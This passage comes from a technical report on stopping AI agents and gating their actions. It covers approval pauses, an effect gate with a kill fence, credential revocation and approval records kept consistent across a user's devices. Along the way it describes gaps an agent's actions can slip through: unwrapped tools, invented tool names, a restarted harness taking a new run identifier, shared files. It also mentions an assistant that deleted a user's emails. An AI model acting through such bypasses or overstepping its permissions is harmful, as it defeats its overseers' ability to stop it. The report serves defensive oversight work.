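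LangChain also offers a ready-made approval component for agents, with two modes. In the default "batched" mode, it examines the model's reply before any tool starts. If one tool needs approval, all the tools from that turn wait, so a refund requested alongside a lookup that needs approval would not go through early. In the newer "per-call" mode, only the tools that need approval wait, and the others run immediately. LangChain recommends the newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

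The change will make agents faster but also remove a safety margin. Under the current default, a developer who forgets to put the email tool on the approval list is still protected whenever the model requests that tool together with a gated one. In per-call mode, the email goes out at once. Anyone upgrading should check that the list includes every tool whose effects matter, or set the mode explicitly.

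The component can also override a rejection. Developers can set a condition for which calls need approval, and the component checks it again when the run resumes. Suppose refunds need approval only outside office hours. The agent requests one at 8:55, and a manager rejects it at 9:05, after the office has opened. The condition no longer applies, so the component ignores the rejection and the tool runs. LangChain warns that the condition must give the same result both times, so it can't depend on the time or a changing balance.

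Per-call mode can also run a tool twice. If a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools with valid answers may run even though their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. LangChain recommends checking all the answers first or sending them one at a time.

These details vary by version and setting, so the surest check is to adapt the stop test described earlier. The tester gives the agent a job with two harmless actions that both need approval and that each write to an outside log. The log should stay empty until someone answers. After one approval and one rejection, it should contain exactly one entry. In a fresh run with both approvals in a single reply, it should contain exactly two. An early entry indicates that an action ran before it was approved, a repeated entry indicates that an action ran twice, and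 a missing entry means that an approval got lost. The tester should then repeat the job with the gate removed from one action, to see whether that action waits for the other's approval or runs without it.

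## Blocking actions at the tool boundary and cutting off credentials

An approval pause can let an action through, and a cancelled tool can still act later. In both cases the framework decides when a tool starts, and nothing checks again just before the action takes place. Khan adds that check with an effect gate at the tool boundary, the point where a tool is about to change something outside the run. The gate can also fence off a stopped run with a lasting rule that refuses every later effect of the run.

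### The three-way argument

In arguing for such a component, Khan assumes that branches of the same step can run at the same time and complete their actions independently. Khan also assumes that an approval request pauses only its own branch, and that nobody can answer it until the step has ended.

These assumptions lead to the three options named in the previous section. If nothing delays a refund in one branch while a person considers a question from another, the refund leaks out before the person answers. If the framework's schedule delays the refund, it also delays every other action in the step, so the actions effectively wait in line. The only other option is for a component outside that schedule to check each action against the recorded decisions and hold back only those still waiting for an answer.

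The three cases cover every possibility almost by definition, so the argument is hard to fault but proves less than it may seem to. It is useful in practice for ruling out simple fixes, since no change to the timing or order of branches will stop the leak while both assumptions hold.

Some software avoids the problem by breaking one of the assumptions. In LangChain's "batched" mode, one approval request holds up every tool from that turn, which breaks the second assumption. The agent supplied with the tau-bench benchmark breaks the first by discarding all but the first tool call in each turn. Both approaches are slower. The argument still applies to a tool that can undo its action, because the action has still happened, but the leak then does less harm.

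The argument also covers only approval pauses. When a tool keeps running on a worker thread after a cancellation, no decision is pending, so the case for a fence rests on Khan's cancellation tests instead. The argument also doesn't show that the gate must sit outside the framework, and Khan accepts that a framework could build one in. He prefers a separate program because one gate can then serve several frameworks and versions without waiting for each vendor's fix, though it adds another service to run.

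### How SoundGate decides

Khan's gate is called SoundGate. A short wrapper around each tool submits the effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers "release". The submission names the run, gives the effect a key that stays the same if the tool repeats it, and indicates whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then works through these checks and stops at the first that applies:

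| Check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Someone has cancelled the run | Refused: cancelled |
| The gate has already released this key in this run | Refused: duplicate |
| A person has rejected it | Refused: rejected |
| It needs approval | Held |
| None of these | Release |

The cancellation check comes first so that a retry or late approval can't restart a stopped run. Cancelling a run also drops all its held effects. If someone approves one of them afterwards, the gate returns "refused: cancelled". A hold applies to only one effect, so other branches can keep reading and computing while it is held.

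How well the gate works depends heavily on the choice of key. Khan's own integrations use descriptive names, such as "refund" followed by the order number. If the shop used the key "late-delivery notice" for all 400 emails, the gate would release the first and refuse the other 399 as duplicates. That mistake is visible and harmless. Using a new key for every attempt is worse, because the gate then treats a repeated payment as a new one. A developer can also compute the key from the tool's inputs, but if a model rewords an email before a retry, the key changes and the customer receives both versions.

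### The 400 emails with a gate

Suppose the shop's script now submits each email to the gate, and five of the 400 emails offer a refund and need the owner's approval. She presses Stop when the gate has released 120 emails and is holding those five.

| Emails | State when Stop arrives | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 119 | Released and handed to the mail company | The gate cannot recall them |
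| 1 | Released, but the script has not handed it over yet | It probably goes out |
| 5 | Held for approval | The gate drops them |
| 275 | Not yet submitted | The gate refuses each one when the script submits it |

The fence has a small gap, as email 120 shows. It refuses new submissions but does not withdraw a release the gate has already given. A script that sends one email at a time can have only one email in this position, but 40 subagents could have 40. If the screen shows "stopped" before those emails leave, they will go out after the user has been told that nothing more will happen. The interface could wait to show "stopped" until every released effect has a known outcome, or the gate could send the emails itself and track which are in progress.

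The script keeps running and receives 275 refusals. If a supervisor restarts it from the top of the list under the same run, the gate refuses all 400. But SoundGate ties both the fence and the duplicate check to the run, so a restarted harness that assigns itself a new run identifier bypasses both, and 120 customers could receive the wrong date twice. A component outside the harness should therefore issue the identifiers, and after an emergency stop it should issue a new one only with a person's permission.

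### Results and proofs

No risky action got past SoundGate during an approval pause in Khan's 1,200 live runs. The gate was tested only in the 215 runs where an action had leaked without it, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.4%.

Those runs tested only approvals. Khan tested the fence separately by letting tools keep running after a cancellation in each of the six frameworks, with a script in place of the model. The gate blocked the late effect in all five repetitions per framework. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but five repetitions could miss a rare collision.

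The gate should also let ordinary work through. Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks from tau-bench both with and without the gate, which was set to approve everything automatically. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that took more than half a minute. Scores differed on eight tasks, and three of those scored higher with the gate. Automatic approval cannot explain those higher scores, so Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of performance.

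*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) provides separate evidence that the tool call is the right place for a check. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro had to complete a verification before changing any records. When the software tracked the agent's phase of work and restricted its tools accordingly, 4.4% of changes still came before verification, about the same share as with no gate, and the success rate fell from 46% to 20%. With a check on each tool call, none of the 467 changes came before verification, and the success rate was 49%.

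Khan also used computer-checked proofs to show that a model of the gate's decision logic never releases the same effect twice, never releases a rejected effect, holds any effect that needs approval until someone decides, and releases nothing from a cancelled run. The proofs hold for any number of runs and keys. The evidence that the actual program matches the model comes from testing. Khan fed both the same 12 million random operations, and their results always matched. Another tool ran the program itself under every possible ordering of two competing threads and found no failures.

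The work uncovered two bugs. In one, a tool could resubmit a held effect with the approval requirement switched off. The gate released the effect, and would have released it again when the approval arrived. The proofs do not cover the wrapper, the network or the operating system.

### What happens when the gate fails

A gate's record of what it has stopped must survive a crash. SoundGate can write each decision to disk before answering, which raises the typical delay under load to 7–11 milliseconds. When Khan killed and restarted it mid-run, the fence and the list of released effects were intact. Held effects are lost, so the agent has to submit them again, which is inconvenient but safe.

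If the wrapper cannot reach the gate, it must block the action, just as a missing stop flag should block a model call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a tool gate with the opposite policy. When one of its checks crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call proceed, so that a programming mistake does not block legitimate work. That is defensible for a gate meant to improve an agent's accuracy, but in an emergency stop, breaking the gate would disable the protection.

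### Closing the ways around the gate

Everything so far depends on complete mediation, which means that no effect can bypass the gate. This is easy to get wrong. The agent started the shop's original script with a single shell command, so a wrapper around the shell tool would have submitted one effect, received one release and let all 400 emails out. The gate therefore has to sit between the script and the mail company.

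A gate can stop an effect that slips past the framework's pause because the gate and the pause work at different levels. The framework can still start the refund too early, but the wrapper's code contacts the payment company only after the release arrives. Only effects that nobody has wrapped can still get through without a release.

Khan describes several ways to secure the condition:

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
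|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Every tool a developer has wrapped | Forgotten tools, and scripts that contact a service directly |
| An automatic search of the source code | Direct calls to known tools | Calls chosen while the program runs, and other companies' code |
| An isolated network | All network traffic from the tool | Shared files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
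| Operating-system rules on connections | New connections to any address except the gate's | The same local channels |
| Operating-system rules on files and local channels | The local channels | Whatever the rules permit |

The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool that has effects takes far more work. Models can make this harder by inventing tool names, as Llama 3.3 did in 117 of 1,000 runs in one of Khan's experiments. If a harness passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, those calls can bypass the gate.

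With wrappers alone, a tool that the developer forgot to wrap acts unnoticed. Isolating the network makes that tool's first attempt to contact the outside world fail with an error, which alerts the developer. Khan ran all five Python frameworks this way, and the operating system refused every unwrapped connection. In a further test, an unconfined tool got out through a shared file, a local connection and shared memory, but stricter rules blocked all three routes. These methods exist only on Linux, and Khan has not tried the equivalents on other systems.

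A tool on an isolated network cannot reach the mail company even after a release, so a forwarding program on the gate's side has to send the email. This is extra work, but it closes the gap at email 120 if the forwarder checks for a stop immediately before sending. The forwarder can also keep the mail key, so the agent never has it.

### Stopping from the operating system

Programs need the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start processes or use the network. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that rules enforced in the kernel are harder for a compromised agent to tamper with because they run outside the agent's process. *ContractWarden* (2026) enforces limits that a person has authorised by denying an agent's file, process and network operations in the kernel before they take effect.

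Linux can also stop a whole group of processes at once, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) describes two controls that do this. "Freeze" suspends every process in the group until someone unfreezes the group, and "kill" ends them all, including any that start while the command is running. Both reach a child process that has left its parent's session, which the signals described earlier would miss.

Freezing is useful when an operator is not yet sure that something is wrong, because the work stays in memory and can continue after a false alarm. It also preserves evidence. But a mailing script resumes where it stopped once it is unfrozen, so the operator should first block its actions at the tool boundary. A frozen process may also hold a database lock that other programs are waiting for.

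Kernel rules are limited by what *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) calls a semantic gap. The kernel receives requests such as "connect" and "write", which look the same whether an agent is sending an email or querying a database. A kernel rule could block all of the shop's script's traffic to the mail company, but it could not release 120 emails and hold the five that offer refunds. AARM, a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, therefore recommends kernel rules as a backstop to a gate that can interpret each action.

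The connection rules Khan tested apply when a program opens a connection. If an operator adds the rules only after pressing Stop, an existing connection to the mail company may keep working, so the rules need to be in place before the run begins.

### Why a revoked credential may still work

Blocking actions at the tool boundary cannot stop emails sent from a machine outside that boundary if the machine has a copy of the mail key. Only the mail company can then refuse the emails, and it will do so only after someone revokes the key.

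Agents often reach a user's accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a person without knowing their password. The application sends an access token with each request and usually also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs for the access token. In the first, the service checks the token with the issuer on each request, so revocation can take effect at once. In the second, the token contains its own expiry time and permissions, so the service can check it without contacting the issuer. Revoking the refresh token then prevents renewal, but the access token may keep working until it expires.

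If the owner revokes a self-contained 60-minute token at minute 10, the agent can keep using it for another 50 minutes. At the original example's rate of about 17 emails a minute, the script would send the remaining 280 in about 16 minutes, so revocation alone might not prevent any of them. Shorter-lived tokens would help, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

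The issuer's answer can also mislead an operator who submits the wrong token. Under the OAuth standard, a server reports success even when it does not recognise the token, on the reasoning that an invalid token is already useless. The harmless test request recommended earlier for a stop test would reveal the mistake.

The standard also lets an application revoke only its own tokens, which is a problem if the application itself is malfunctioning. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes letting an outside security tool ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. A success reply would mean only that revocation had begun, and notice of completion is optional. The request would also log the user out everywhere. Chen and Su (2026), in *Authorization revocation*, note that revoking an agent's access under the current standard does not revoke the tokens of subagents to which it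 has delegated work. Both proposals are drafts, and Parecki's was due to expire in August 2026.

### Continuous revocation signals

In a newer approach, the issuer notifies services as soon as something changes. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the Shared Signals Framework, which carries such notices between companies, and a companion standard that defines their content. The companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), includes notices for a revoked session and a changed credential, and covers "human or robotic users". According to the *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (OpenID Foundation, 2026), a working group was still revising the interoperability rules in September 2026, so products from different companies may not yet work together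 smoothly.

Microsoft already uses such signals in Entra ID, its login service for businesses. It aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The security company ERNW tested how well this works in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the signals. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes, long enough for the shop's script to send another 85 emails. ERNW measured each case only three times, so these figures are rough.

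Even if the service supports the signals, the application must request a token that responds to them. An ordinary token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account. Tokens that respond to the signals can last up to 28 hours, on the assumption that a signal will end them sooner if necessary. ERNW found such long lifetimes at only seven of the 33 services. An administrator can restore the normal lifetime by setting how often users must sign in. Anyone relying on these signals to stop an agent should check which type of token the agent holds.

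### Fence, revoke, kill, reconcile

These controls work best in a particular order. The operator can start the first three within about a second, without waiting for each to finish.

| Step | Why it comes at this point | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence the run | It blocks every effect that passes through the gate, including late ones | Milliseconds once the order reaches the gate | A gate that must always be available |
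| Revoke its credentials | The delay starts early, and revocation covers copies outside the gate | Seconds to more than an hour | Other work that uses the same credentials also stops |
| Kill its processes | Nothing they do while shutting down can pass the gate | Usually seconds | Unsaved work and half-finished local changes |
| Reconcile the records | The list of effects no longer grows | Minutes to days | Staff time |

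The operator should normally set the fence and revoke the key before killing the processes, even though killing them is the most familiar control. Otherwise, a surviving child process or a restarted harness could keep sending requests with a valid key and no fence to block them. If the gate does not cover the damage, as when a script is deleting files on the local disk, the operator should freeze or kill the process immediately and set the fence afterwards.

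Revocation needs some preparation. If the shop has a single mail key, revoking it also prevents the owner from withdrawing queued emails or reading the delivery log. Whoever handles emergencies therefore needs a separate credential that no agent can use. Giving each run its own key also makes it possible to revoke one run's access without interrupting the shop's other work.

### Actions that have already left

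A gate cannot undo an effect that another company has already accepted. Khan describes SoundGate as an admission barrier and leaves repairs to compensation, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one. A refund compensates for a payment, and a correction compensates for an email with the wrong date, though the customer has still read the original. Khan points to Atomix, a system that delays the effects it can and compensates for the others when a task fails. Compensation works only where a suitable opposite action exists.

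Some actions have several stages, and a stop can occur between them. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If a person approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the gate prevents the payment, but the money stays reserved until someone releases it. Khan recommends treating each stage as a separate effect with its own key and putting the human decision at the stage that cannot be reversed.

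Compensation is itself an effect, so the fence blocks it from the stopped run. This is useful because an agent that has just sent 120 wrong emails should not write the apology unsupervised. A person can start a new run, with its own approvals, to make the repairs.

Before repairing anything, the shop has to know what happened. The gate's log is a good start but lists only permissions. For email 120 it shows a release, which doesn't reveal whether the script handed the email over before it died. Retrying under the same run and key won't work either, since the gate refuses a second release even if the email never left. The log of tool calls recommended earlier fills this gap if it also records each result. For email 120, the entry might look like this:

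| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and key | Late-delivery run, notice to customer 120 |
| Released | 14:02:09 |
| Sent to | The mail company, with the key as a reference |
| Confirmation | None |
| Status | Unknown |
| Checks so far | 14:10, no record at the mail company |
| Next check | 15:10, by the shop owner |

If the mail company has no record of the request, the request may still be on its way or the company's log may be behind. The status should stay "unknown" until the company confirms what happened or the request can no longer take effect. If the owner then decides to contact customer 120, she should use a new key and note the old one beside it. She should not retry a payment while its status is unknown, unless the payment company recognises the original reference and will refuse to charge twice.

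## Keeping approvals consistent across a user's devices

Software that holds an action for approval often shows the request on several screens at once. Suppose a shop's agent tries to refund £200, and the request appears on the laptop at the counter, on the owner's phone and in a chat app. The owner may tap "Allow" just as an employee at the laptop clicks "Deny". The owner's answer may arrive late because her phone had no signal, or she may press a button that is still on her screen after someone else has answered.

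Approvals can become inconsistent even within one program on one computer. Omry's June 2026 post, *Sub-agent approval buttons shown in 3 places*, described three Allow buttons for the same request in Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. They appeared in the conversation, in a status line above the input box, and in a pop-up that opened from the status line. After the user approved the request in the conversation, the status line kept showing "Allow" for some time. The pop-up sometimes left out the command that was waiting. Omry did not report that any command ran twice, but warned that leftover buttons can lead users to approve a request twice and leave them unsure whether a command has run. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the bug and recommended using the button in the conversation, which stays accurate.

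### Answering from a terminal or a phone

GitHub lets users answer its Copilot command-line agent from the terminal, the GitHub website or a phone app. All three stay active, and Copilot uses whichever response it receives first. Only the account that started the session can answer remotely. Every response goes to the user's own computer, where the agent runs, so a single program determines which arrived first.

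Claude Code follows the same rule when it forwards an approval request to a chat app such as Telegram, a feature still in preview. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the request also stays open in the terminal, and Claude Code applies the first answer and drops the other. A chat reply must contain "yes" or "no" and the request's five-letter code. The codes leave out the letter l because it looks like a 1 on a phone. The other 25 letters give about 9.8 million possible codes, so an old reply is very unlikely to match a new request.

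If a reply has the wrong code, Claude Code drops it without showing an error. If the user types "no" but forgets the code, the reply goes to the model as an ordinary message and the request stays open. The user may believe she has refused the action, but it is only blocked until someone at the terminal allows it.

Both products depend on one program that keeps running. An application that restarts or runs as several copies needs a record that every copy can read. TanStack makes a development kit for AI applications with a mode in which the server rebuilds open approvals from the message history that the user's device sends. TanStack warns that the kit does not guarantee in this mode that an approval survives a restart or takes effect only once.

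### One record for each request

OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails, has published a detailed design note for a replacement approval system, *Multi-surface operator approvals*. The earlier system, described in the June 2026 edition of *Exec approvals*, already let approvers answer from Slack, Telegram and other chat apps. But according to the design note, its server kept open requests in memory and discarded settled ones after 15 seconds. The guarantee that the first answer would take effect held only within one running process.

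The new design gives each request one row in a database on the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server. The devices display that row and submit answers to it, and no device keeps a version of its own. A request is always in one of five states:

| State | How a request gets there | May the action run? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent has asked and nobody has answered | No |
| Allowed | An authorised person says yes before the deadline | Yes |
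| Denied | A person says no, the server has no way to reach a reviewer, or trusted software returns an unreadable answer | No |
| Expired | The deadline passes | No |
| Cancelled | The run ends, or the server shuts down or restarts | No |

A request leaves "pending" once and never changes state again. The server enforces this with a compare-and-set, a database update that succeeds only if the record still has the expected value. In simplified form, an "Allow" for the refund looks like this:

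```
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'allowed'
WHERE id = 'refund-17'
  AND status = 'pending'
  AND deadline > current_time
```

If "Allow" and "Deny" arrive almost together, the database processes one before the other. The first update changes the request's status, so the second finds no pending request and changes nothing. If updates didn't require the request to be pending, the second answer would overwrite the first, perhaps after the refund had gone out.

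When an update changes nothing, the server reads the row again to find out why, and its reply depends on what it finds:

- **The same answer is already there.** The server reports success. A phone that lost its connection before receiving confirmation can therefore safely send its answer again.
- **A different answer is already there.** The server replies that the new answer did not count and returns the one that did.
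- **The deadline has passed.** The server marks the request as expired.
- **The request does not exist, or this person may not see it.** The reply is "not found" in both cases, so an outsider cannot learn which requests exist.

The server uses its own clock to determine whether an answer is in time. According to OpenClaw's June manual, requests to run a command expired after 30 minutes by default, so a request made at 14:00 would expire at 14:30. An answer at exactly 14:30 is late, even if the phone's clock is slow and the phone still shows two minutes remaining.

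The "first" answer is the one that reaches the server first, so an owner's "Allow" can take effect even if an employee on a slow connection clicked "Deny" a moment earlier. Sorting answers by when people pressed the buttons might seem fairer, but the server would have to trust each device's clock and wait in case an earlier answer was still on its way.

### One use per approval, and none after a restart

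"Allow once" needs a second guard because a fault in the harness could start an approved action twice. Just before the action starts, OpenClaw's design uses another compare-and-set to record the time the approval was used, which succeeds only if that field is still empty. The original decision stays in the record, which the server keeps for 30 days.

This guard limits how often an action can start but cannot show whether the action succeeded. If the harness crashes just after it marks the approval as used, the outcome is unknown, and somebody has to check with the payment company before asking for a new approval.

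A restart cancels every pending request because OpenClaw keeps the full command only in memory. The command may contain passwords or other sensitive details, so the database stores only a safe summary. Someone who presses an old button after a restart learns that the server restarted, and the agent has to ask again. This is less convenient than in the frameworks described earlier that save a paused run and resume it days later, but it prevents an old approval from starting a command after a restart.

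### Approving the exact command

A consistent record helps little if the agent can change an action after someone has approved it. The October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how OpenClaw ties an approval to one command. For a command on another machine, OpenClaw saves the command and its working directory with the request, then runs the saved version and ignores any edits to either. It also tries to record the contents of the script that the command runs. If the script changes between approval and launch, OpenClaw does not run the command. If it cannot identify exactly one script file, it refuses to run the command based on an approval.

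According to OpenClaw's release notes, the protection covers the reviewed command and script, but the interpreter and the libraries a script depends on can still change its behaviour. In the shop's case, OpenClaw would catch a change to the mailing script but might miss a change to the address list if the script reads the list from a second file.

A small screen can also hide what the user is approving. When Claude Code forwards a request to a chat app, Anthropic cuts the preview of the tool's input to 200 characters. At 20 characters per email address, the preview has room for the addresses of only ten of the shop's 400 customers. When the text does not fit, the safer design is to offer "Deny" on the phone but require the user to open the full request before allowing it.

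Bernstein, another program for supervising agents, ties each approval to the request as the person saw it. *Approval cards v2* describes a card with the proposed action, the agent's stated reason, the likely impact, instructions for undoing the action, and a deadline. Bernstein computes a hash of the card, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the card is altered. An answer counts only if it includes that hash, so a "yes" to one card cannot approve an altered one. The log can later show both what the approver was told and what she decided.

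Bernstein's card names the tool but shows its inputs only as another hash, which nobody can read. The approver may therefore have to rely on the agent's own explanation to learn who is getting the refund and how much it is.

### Old buttons and shared links

After someone answers an approval request, every other device should remove its buttons. In OpenClaw's design, the server saves the location of each message it has sent so that it can update the message later, even after a restart. A message may finish sending just after someone has answered elsewhere, so the server also checks the request's state when it saves the location. If the request is already settled, the server updates the new message right away.

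Some chat apps don't let OpenClaw update an approval message after the request is settled. QQ, a Chinese messaging service, gives it no way to edit or delete a message or remove its buttons, so the "Allow" button stays in the chat and the user learns what happened only by pressing it. This is confusing but harmless, because the server rejects the late answer. If the server fails to update a device's screen, the decision still stands, and the device can fetch it later.

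Subagents complicate the clean-up because their approval requests can also appear in the conversations of the agents that started them. OpenClaw saves the list of those conversations when it creates a request and later sends the result to the same list. Otherwise, a conversation that had lost its connection to the subagent in the meantime would keep showing the request as open.

Each request also has a link that opens it on its own page. OpenClaw describes the link as "a locator, not authority", meaning that having the link doesn't give someone the right to answer. To answer, a person needs a login, permission to handle approvals, and the right to review that particular request. If a request names the devices that may review it, the device that made the request has no automatic right to approve it.

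Every additional place where a user can answer an approval request needs the same checks. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 let a user without approval rights approve commands through chat, because that route skipped the permission check.

### How much of the design has shipped

Most of the design appears to be in use. The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describe a single lasting record shared by browsers and phones, where the first valid answer settles the request. They also list the separate approval page, review on Android phones, iPhones and the Apple Watch, and the cancellation of pending requests when someone aborts a run. Notifications from the browser app now change once a request is settled or expires.

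The release also includes fixes to prevent cancelled approvals from replaying and to tell reviewing devices when a request has expired. A single record evidently does not prevent every error, since each device and code path still has to use it correctly. It is unclear whether OpenClaw has finished the system for updating old chat messages after a restart, because no entry in the list of approval changes clearly covers it.

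The design's rule that silence never counts as approval has probably not taken full effect. The October manual still includes a setting, "askFallback", that decides what happens when a request times out or no approver is reachable. By default it blocks the command, but its most permissive value adds no restriction beyond the general policy, so an unanswered command can run if that policy permits it. This difficulty was foreseen in the design note, because users already relied on the older behaviour. Anyone using OpenClaw should check that "askFallback" is set to "deny" on every machine where the agent can run commands.

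### Allow, Deny and Stop within half a second

In this example of what the record can and cannot do, the owner allows the refund on her phone, an employee denies it on the laptop, and someone then presses Stop before the refund starts. The times below are in seconds on the server's clock.

| Time | Event | First answer wins, no final check | With a final check for a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | "Allow" arrives from the phone | The request becomes "allowed" | The request becomes "allowed" |
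| 10.3 | "Deny" arrives from the laptop | The server refuses it as too late | The server refuses it as too late |
| 10.4 | Stop arrives | The server cancels pending requests, but this one is no longer pending | The server also marks the run as stopped |
| 10.6 | The harness is about to start the refund | The refund goes out | The harness finds the mark and does not start the refund |

In the third column, every approval rule works correctly, but the refund still goes out 0.2 seconds after the Stop. The request left "pending" at 10.2, so cancelling pending requests at 10.4 doesn't affect it. The software has to check for a stop again just before the refund goes out. A gate with a fence makes this check before every effect.

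That check belongs in the same database transaction that marks the approval as used. If the harness checked at 10.58 and started the refund at 10.60, the refund would go ahead despite a Stop at 10.59. With a single transaction, the database puts the Stop and the use of the approval in order. If the Stop comes first, the refund doesn't start; otherwise, the refund counts as already under way.

OpenClaw has addressed at least part of this. According to its manual, cancelling a turn invalidates any approval still pending for a command on another machine, and a late approval cannot restart it. The release notes list fixes that stop cancelled commands for other machines before they run, which is closer to the situation at 10.4. When a scheduled job uses an "always allow" permission, OpenClaw checks immediately before launch that nobody has revoked it.

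With the final check in place, the screens should change as follows:

| Time | Phone | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | "Allowed. Not started yet." | "Allowed from the phone. Not started yet." |
| 10.3 | No change | "Your denial came too late. Press Stop to block the refund." |
| 10.4 | "Stop requested." | "Stop requested." |
| 10.6 | "Blocked by Stop. No refund sent." | "Blocked by Stop. No refund sent." |

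The chat app should show the same status as the phone, but no buttons. If there were no final check, the last line on every screen would have to read "Refund started after Stop. Outcome unknown", followed by the result once the payment company confirms it.

The laptop's message at 10.3 matters most, because a screen that only replaced the "Deny" button with "Resolved" could make the employee think the denial had worked. The messages will also reach the devices a little later than the table suggests, so the laptop may still show an open question when the employee clicks.

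### Other ways to settle conflicting answers

GitHub, Anthropic and OpenClaw all document first-answer-wins. It is a sensible default for one person with several devices, because she seldom disagrees with herself and wants the work to continue. But it gives a mistaken tap on "Allow" the same force as a considered decision. Two other rules offer more protection at the cost of speed:

| Rule | Result for the refund if nobody presses Stop | When it suits | Main drawback |
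|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wins | The refund goes out at 10.6 | One person with several devices, and actions that are easy to reverse | A mistaken "Allow" stands |
| Any denial wins | The denial at 10.3 blocks it | Actions that are hard to reverse, where any of several colleagues may object | Approved actions have to wait for possible objections |
| Two people must approve | The denial at 10.3 blocks it after only one approval | Large payments, or deleting important records | Work stops when either person is away |

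Denial-wins worked here only because 0.4 seconds passed between the approval and the start of the refund. If the refund had started at 10.25, the denial would have come too late. The rule therefore needs a fixed waiting period after each approval. A ten-second wait is short for a single refund, but an agent that requests 50 approvals an hour would spend more than eight minutes of that hour waiting.

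The rule also needs a different record from OpenClaw's, in which an "allowed" request can never change. The new record would have to let a denial replace an approval until the action starts, and the same compare-and-set would check whether it has started.

For two-person approval, the server has to count people instead of devices. Otherwise, the owner could satisfy the rule by approving once on her phone and again on her laptop. If each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of bad refunds and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of them. The improvement is likely to be smaller because the second reviewer may trust the first. Requiring two people also makes a timely answer less likely. If each person answers within the 30-minute limit 80% of the time, and their availability is unrelated, both will do so only 64% of the time.

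A shop could use different approval rules for different actions. It could accept the first answer for looking up an order, let any denial block an email to all its customers, and require two people to approve a refund above £1,000. The server should set the rule when it creates the request, so that neither the agent nor the first person to answer can choose an easier one.

### Why Stop overrides earlier approvals

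None of these rules should apply to Stop. An approval permits one action based on what the approver knew at the time, while a Stop comes later and usually means somebody has learned something new, such as that the emails give the wrong date. A Stop should therefore cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, the person pressing it would have to remember them all and withdraw them one by one.

An unnecessary stop also does less harm than a late one. It delays work that a person can restart, while waiting for someone to confirm a stop may let through payments that nobody can recover. If a stop had to come from two of the shop's three devices, an employee at the laptop could not stop anything while the phone was offline and nobody was reading the chat. One person must therefore be able to trigger a stop with a single action, as with the stop button on a factory machine.

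A Stop is also easier to keep consistent across devices than an approval. A run can change from active to stopped but never back, so two Stops from different devices do not conflict. The result is the same if they arrive twice or in either order. The server only has to save the Stop and then notify the other devices, without consulting them first.

A stop should treat approvals according to how far they have progressed:

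- **Pending requests become cancelled.** Anyone who answers one afterwards should see that somebody stopped the run.
- **Approvals that nobody has used stay in the record but lose their effect.** Keeping the word "allowed" lets an investigator see that one person approved the action and another stopped it.
- **Approved actions already under way need the other controls**, such as ending the process or asking the payment company to cancel.
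- **Permissions to "always allow" need a review before anyone restarts the work.**

Permissions in the last group are easy to miss because they outlive the run. In OpenClaw, choosing "always allow" on a request from a scheduled job lets that job repeat the exact command without asking. By default, the permission lasts until somebody revokes it, and it survives pausing and re-enabling the job. For some tools, a permission covers any input, and a session that is already running may keep using it after an administrator removes it from the settings. An operator who stops a misbehaving job should therefore check the list of permissions, revoke the relevant ones and start a fresh session.

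### When a phone or the agent's computer is offline

An offline phone can't send the owner's answer until it reconnects. If that takes an hour, OpenClaw's server would normally refuse the answer as expired. But if the request is still open, an "Allow" tapped 20 minutes earlier will count, even if the owner has since changed her mind. An app can avoid this by discarding an approval it can't send immediately and asking the user to try again. If the user taps Stop, the app should instead keep trying to send it, show "not sent" until the server confirms it, and specify the run so that a late Stop can't end a different one.

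Notifications are not reliable enough for approval deadlines to depend on them. Anthropic says notifications from Claude Code may arrive late or not at all for several reasons, including Focus modes on iPhones and battery saving on Android. Claude Code also skips phone notifications while the user is typing in the connected terminal. Its permission requests stay open until somebody answers, but most other dialogs it forwards close after five minutes by default, and Claude Code then continues without taking the proposed action. An open-ended request suits a long overnight job, but someone who answers in the morning should first check that the facts behind it haven't changed.

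Losing the connection to the computer where the agent runs is more serious. GitHub's remote control then stops working until the computer is back online. In Claude Code, the phone or browser may show "Can't reach", and Anthropic cautions that this does not show whether the agent is still working. A script that has already started may well still be running. The interface should show the state as unknown, and the user needs another way to stop the run, such as revoking the agent's keys or going to the machine, as Yue did. The earlier rule that an unreachable stop flag blocks the next model call also helps, provided the flag is on another computer.

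### Lost and stolen devices

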